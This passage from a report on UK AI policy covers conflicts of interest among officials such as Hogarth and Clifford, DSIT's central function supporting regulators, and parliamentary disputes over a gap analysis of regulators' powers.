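Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, throughout his time as chair. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within the institute's scope, and out of government purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest. He also promised not to share non-public information from his public role with his outside interests. These are standard precautions, but they are weaker than selling the financial interests, because they depend heavily on the person continuing to follow them.

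The same difficulty arose on a larger scale with the Expert Exchange programme, which brought more than 100 outside experts into DSIT in 2023–24. Donelan told MPs it was a "two-way street" that would also send civil servants into industry. She also cited outside recruits when peers asked about scientific staff. Recruiting them was probably the quickest way to get that knowledge. But a specialist who joins government temporarily may well expect to return to the industry afterwards, and selling investments does not remove that conflict of interest.

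The House of Lords report warned of a wider danger, regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. It said this could happen without any lobbying, because officials lacked technical knowledge and relied on a narrow pool of private expertise. The committee wanted more industry links, but also more training for officials and structured challenge of policy by people outside the team that wrote it. Replying to Donelan on 2 May, Stowell (2024) was disappointed that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards, which she wrote needed "to go beyond declaring interests".

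She had a point, because Munby's review thoroughly covered what Hogarth owned but could not have dealt with the institute's dependence on the companies it tested, a problem that would have existed even if he had never bought shares. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* cited an April 2024 Politico report that the institute had not yet been able to test new models extensively before release, even though leading companies had agreed to this at the summit.

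Clifford's career is an example of how the same people move between government and the private sector. In November 2023 he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would go "back to private sector life" once his work on the summit ended that week. He was already chair of Aria, the research agency, and chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start companies. In 2024 he led the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of how Britain could benefit from AI. Munby agreed the measures for managing his conflicts of interest in that role, and DSIT published them in his terms of appointment. When asked how many potential conflicts there had been, the department said it did not hold a total.

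By September 2026 Clifford had accepted a senior post at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of Aria. Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the post "a global lobbying role" and saw "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research Aria funds involves AI. She asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs, and whether any conflict was too serious to manage by Clifford recusing himself from particular decisions.

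Munby had left more than a year earlier and had no part in this decision, but her agreement with Hogarth is a useful comparison because it treated shares in the same company, Anthropic, as incompatible with chairing the Taskforce. Aria does not test Anthropic's models, as the institute does, so its chair has less opportunity to favour the company. However, a senior job is at least as strong a tie as a shareholding, and Clifford could not give it up at a fixed price and carry on as before. Recusal might be enough if only a few of Aria's decisions involved Anthropic's business, but so much of its research uses AI that he might have to recuse himself often.

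## The team supporting regulators on AI

The AI Safety Institute tests the most advanced models. For everyday uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, the government relied on existing regulators. It explained this approach in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament on 29 March, seven weeks after DSIT was created.

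Regulators were to apply five principles in their own fields. AI should be safe, secure and robust; suitably transparent and explainable; and fair. Someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision and seek redress.

Ministers argued that the risk of AI depends on how it is used. A chatbot that answers customers of an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients, and a medical regulator is better placed than a general one to write rules for the medical chatbot. Ministers thought a separate AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably clash with existing regulators.

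The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, unless experience showed that it was unnecessary. A regulator under this duty would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its field needed no action. Even this mild duty could matter, because some regulators had told the government that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all. Regulators can act only within the powers Parliament gives them, so one whose founding law doesn't mention explainability might well hesitate to demand it.

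### What the central function did

If dozens of bodies apply the same principles separately, they may contradict each other or leave something out. The government had proposed a small coordinating layer in 2022, and many respondents wanted more coordination. In the white paper, the government therefore promised a set of central functions, which it would run itself at first and might later hand to an independent body.

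DSIT was to keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new ones and check whether the system was working. The risks it monitored would include unlikely but catastrophic ones, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. It would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, and give technical support to small regulators without AI specialists.

The team also had to find out what stopped regulators from applying the principles, whether a narrow remit, weak powers or a lack of skills. The white paper lists this work, called a gap analysis, among the central functions. The government had said it would do one before MPs asked for it.

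By December 2023 the team was growing within DSIT. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the team was "not a regulator per se" but "a support function, in essence, to the existing regulators", which would go on making and enforcing the rules. Emran Mian, the director general responsible for the team, told peers in February 2024 that it sat in the AI policy directorate. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), he said that the AI Safety Institute studied the models themselves, while the team monitored the risks of using them, such as disinformation and financial crime.

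The team's size is harder to establish. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK Government's response to the consultation on the white paper, describes a new team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law, but gives no headcount. It reports that AI staff across the policy directorate and the institute grew from around 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of the year, with plans for more than 270 in 2024. Baroness Stowell said her committee had written to ask about the central function's resources and had received no further information. When she asked again at the hearing, Donelan spoke about the overall growth in AI staff.

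DSIT set the team up faster than it had planned. According to *The UK's New AI Proposals*, JD Supra's legal summary of the white paper, DSIT planned to respond to the consultation within six months and to have a first version of the central function only after a year or more. The response took over ten months, but the risk team was in place by then.

### The argument over a gap analysis

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee liked working through existing regulators, but it had recommended a gap analysis in its 2023 interim report. Its chair, Greg Clark, pressed Mian on this on 8 November 2023. Mian told the committee that the government saw no need for an AI bill because it had "not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with the risks.

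When Clark asked about particular regulators, Mian said DSIT had assessed that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, needed no more powers. Clark asked to see the assessment, and Mian agreed to cover the point in the white paper response or a letter. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election. Mian did not know, but said the response would address it.

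Clark said it would be a "most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed changing. Mian replied that the law was already changing. Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act, which gave new powers to the communications regulator, Ofcom, and it was debating a bill that would do the same for the competition regulator. Clark thought this proved his point, because other regulators might also need new powers but had no bill before Parliament.

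Clark had the stronger argument in that exchange. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone has looked for it, and Mian could not show the committee that anyone had looked at the Electoral Commission.

Munby and Donelan faced the same question on 13 December. Graham Stringer asked whether the gap analysis had begun, and Donelan said such work was a core part of what the central function did. When Clark asked whether DSIT would publish it, she said the department had "not done it as formally as you are identifying". She argued that AI was changing so quickly that an analysis done now might be totally different in a few months, so the department had to keep repeating it.

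Munby called it "a systematic approach", because officials were going through all the regulators and asking each about its capabilities, its powers and the principles. Her answer is compatible with Donelan's, since officials can do this without writing a formal report, but it gave MPs nothing to examine. Clark compared AI to the pandemic, as a threat whose source nobody could predict, and asked whether DSIT could share the analysis and keep it updated. Munby said, without giving a date, that "there may come a point where it is appropriate to share more details".

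### Munby's case for guidance over new powers

Munby then explained why she had no list of gaps to give them. Conversations with regulators often began with capability, such as whether a regulator had the right expertise on its board. As regulators learned more, they sometimes decided they no longer needed a power they had originally wanted, so an early list might have included requests they would later drop. She told Clark that the department would of course have acted if she could have said clearly "These are exactly the three gaps", but most of the conversations were not leading to such a clear answer.

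Munby also argued that regulators typically had the legislation they needed, and that the remaining task was to explain how to comply with it. British regulation is largely "outcome-based", meaning that the law sets out what must or must not happen but not how to achieve it. A ban on unfair treatment, for example, applies whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision.

Munby's example was data protection law, which already contains obligations on fairness and non-discrimination. Suppose a recruitment company uses AI to shortlist applicants, as a fictional company in the white paper does. If the software was trained on past hiring decisions, it may mark down people from groups that employers rarely chose. The company must already process personal data fairly, and the ICO can take action if it does not, so a new power would add little. The practical difficulty is that the company may not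 know how to test for bias, what to ask its supplier or what to tell a rejected applicant. Munby said that was a question for ICO guidance.

The ICO had updated its guidance on AI to include fairness, and Mian told MPs that it had already taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions. Matt Clifford, who gave evidence alongside him in November, similarly argued that medicines have to meet the same standard "whether they are designed by a human or a machine". He thought regulators might need new skills and people for this, but not new powers.

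Munby's account of regulators changing their minds is harder to assess, because she did not name any of them or say how often it happened. It also does not explain why DSIT could not publish a dated analysis and revise it, as Clark had suggested. Two months later the department announced a consultation on its register of AI risks, which presumably change at least as fast as regulators' powers. Munby did not argue that a public list of weak regulators would show companies where they were least likely to be caught, which might have been a better reason not to publish.

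### Where no regulator has the job

Guidance works only if some regulator has the right remit. The ICO has an unusually broad remit because data protection law covers so many sectors. Self-driving vehicles, an example in the white paper, are a harder case. The law keeps roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, but a car driven by software has no human driver to license. Regulators could not solve that alone, and by February 2024 the government had a bill on automated vehicles before Parliament.

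General-purpose models, which companies can adapt for almost any task, leave a larger gap. Clifford had called them "the one exception" to his argument that regulators did not need new powers. In its February response, the UK Government accepted that the developers of these models had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the field, and that the models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit.

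The response includes another fictional recruitment case, which shows the limits of Munby's example. An accountancy firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be responsible and the supplier might sometimes be, but it would be difficult to hold the foreign company responsible, even though its model caused the problem.

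Better guidance could help the accountancy firm choose and test its software, but could not enable it to repair someone else's model. Mian had told MPs that businesses usually settle such questions by contract, though he accepted that a small company might struggle to get enough information from a much larger one.

Munby had said only that regulators "typically" had the legislation they needed, which allows for exceptions. But this exception was important, because Mian himself had described the development and deployment of these models as the fastest-moving part of the field.

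### Ten million pounds and a promised review

In their February response, ministers gave the committee some of what it wanted. They promised that DSIT would work with other departments and the regulators to look for "potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits", but they set no date and did not promise to publish the results. The response's passage on elections lists recent laws and the work of the Defending Democracy Taskforce, but does not assess the Electoral Commission's powers.

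Ministers also asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each was to analyse the risks in its sector and compare its current capability with what it needed. This would make part of a gap analysis public, although the regulators would be assessing themselves.

Ministers had still not decided whether to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. They still preferred the flexibility of a voluntary system, and said their decision would depend partly on the regulators' plans and the review of powers. In December Clark had asked how a one-clause bill containing the duty could stifle innovation, and Donelan had answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. The government's response made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, but only once the government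 understood the risks better.

The government announced £10 million to help regulators build expertise and practical tools. At the Lords hearing the same day, Baroness Harding asked whether the agencies that deal with AI's harms had received bigger budgets. Donelan gave a long answer, and Harding replied, "Forgive me, but that sounded like no, they do not have more money." Donelan pointed to the £10 million and said regulators' ordinary budgets were a matter for the departments responsible for them.

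The sum was a tenth of the Frontier AI Taskforce's start-up funding, and regulators across the economy had to share it. Donelan told the Communications and Digital Committee that the government first needed to identify what the money should pay for, "rather than just giving them a load of cash". Julian David, chief executive of the technology trade association techUK, welcomed the funding and asked the government to get the central function "up and running" and identify the gaps in the regulatory system, according to ITPro's *The UK government wants to upskill regulators*.

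The Commons committee published its final report in May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for the general election. It said the £10 million was clearly not enough and wanted the next government to publish a gap analysis as soon as practicable. It was then too late to change any regulator's powers in that Parliament, as Clark had warned Mian six months earlier.

Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, proposed requirements for the developers of the most powerful models but did not mention a duty on regulators. That December, Peter Kyle, appearing with Munby, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a new Regulatory Innovation Office was "up and running and piloting", and presented it as a reform that industry had called for. When Munby left in July 2025, Parliament had passed neither the requirements for developers nor the duty on regulators.
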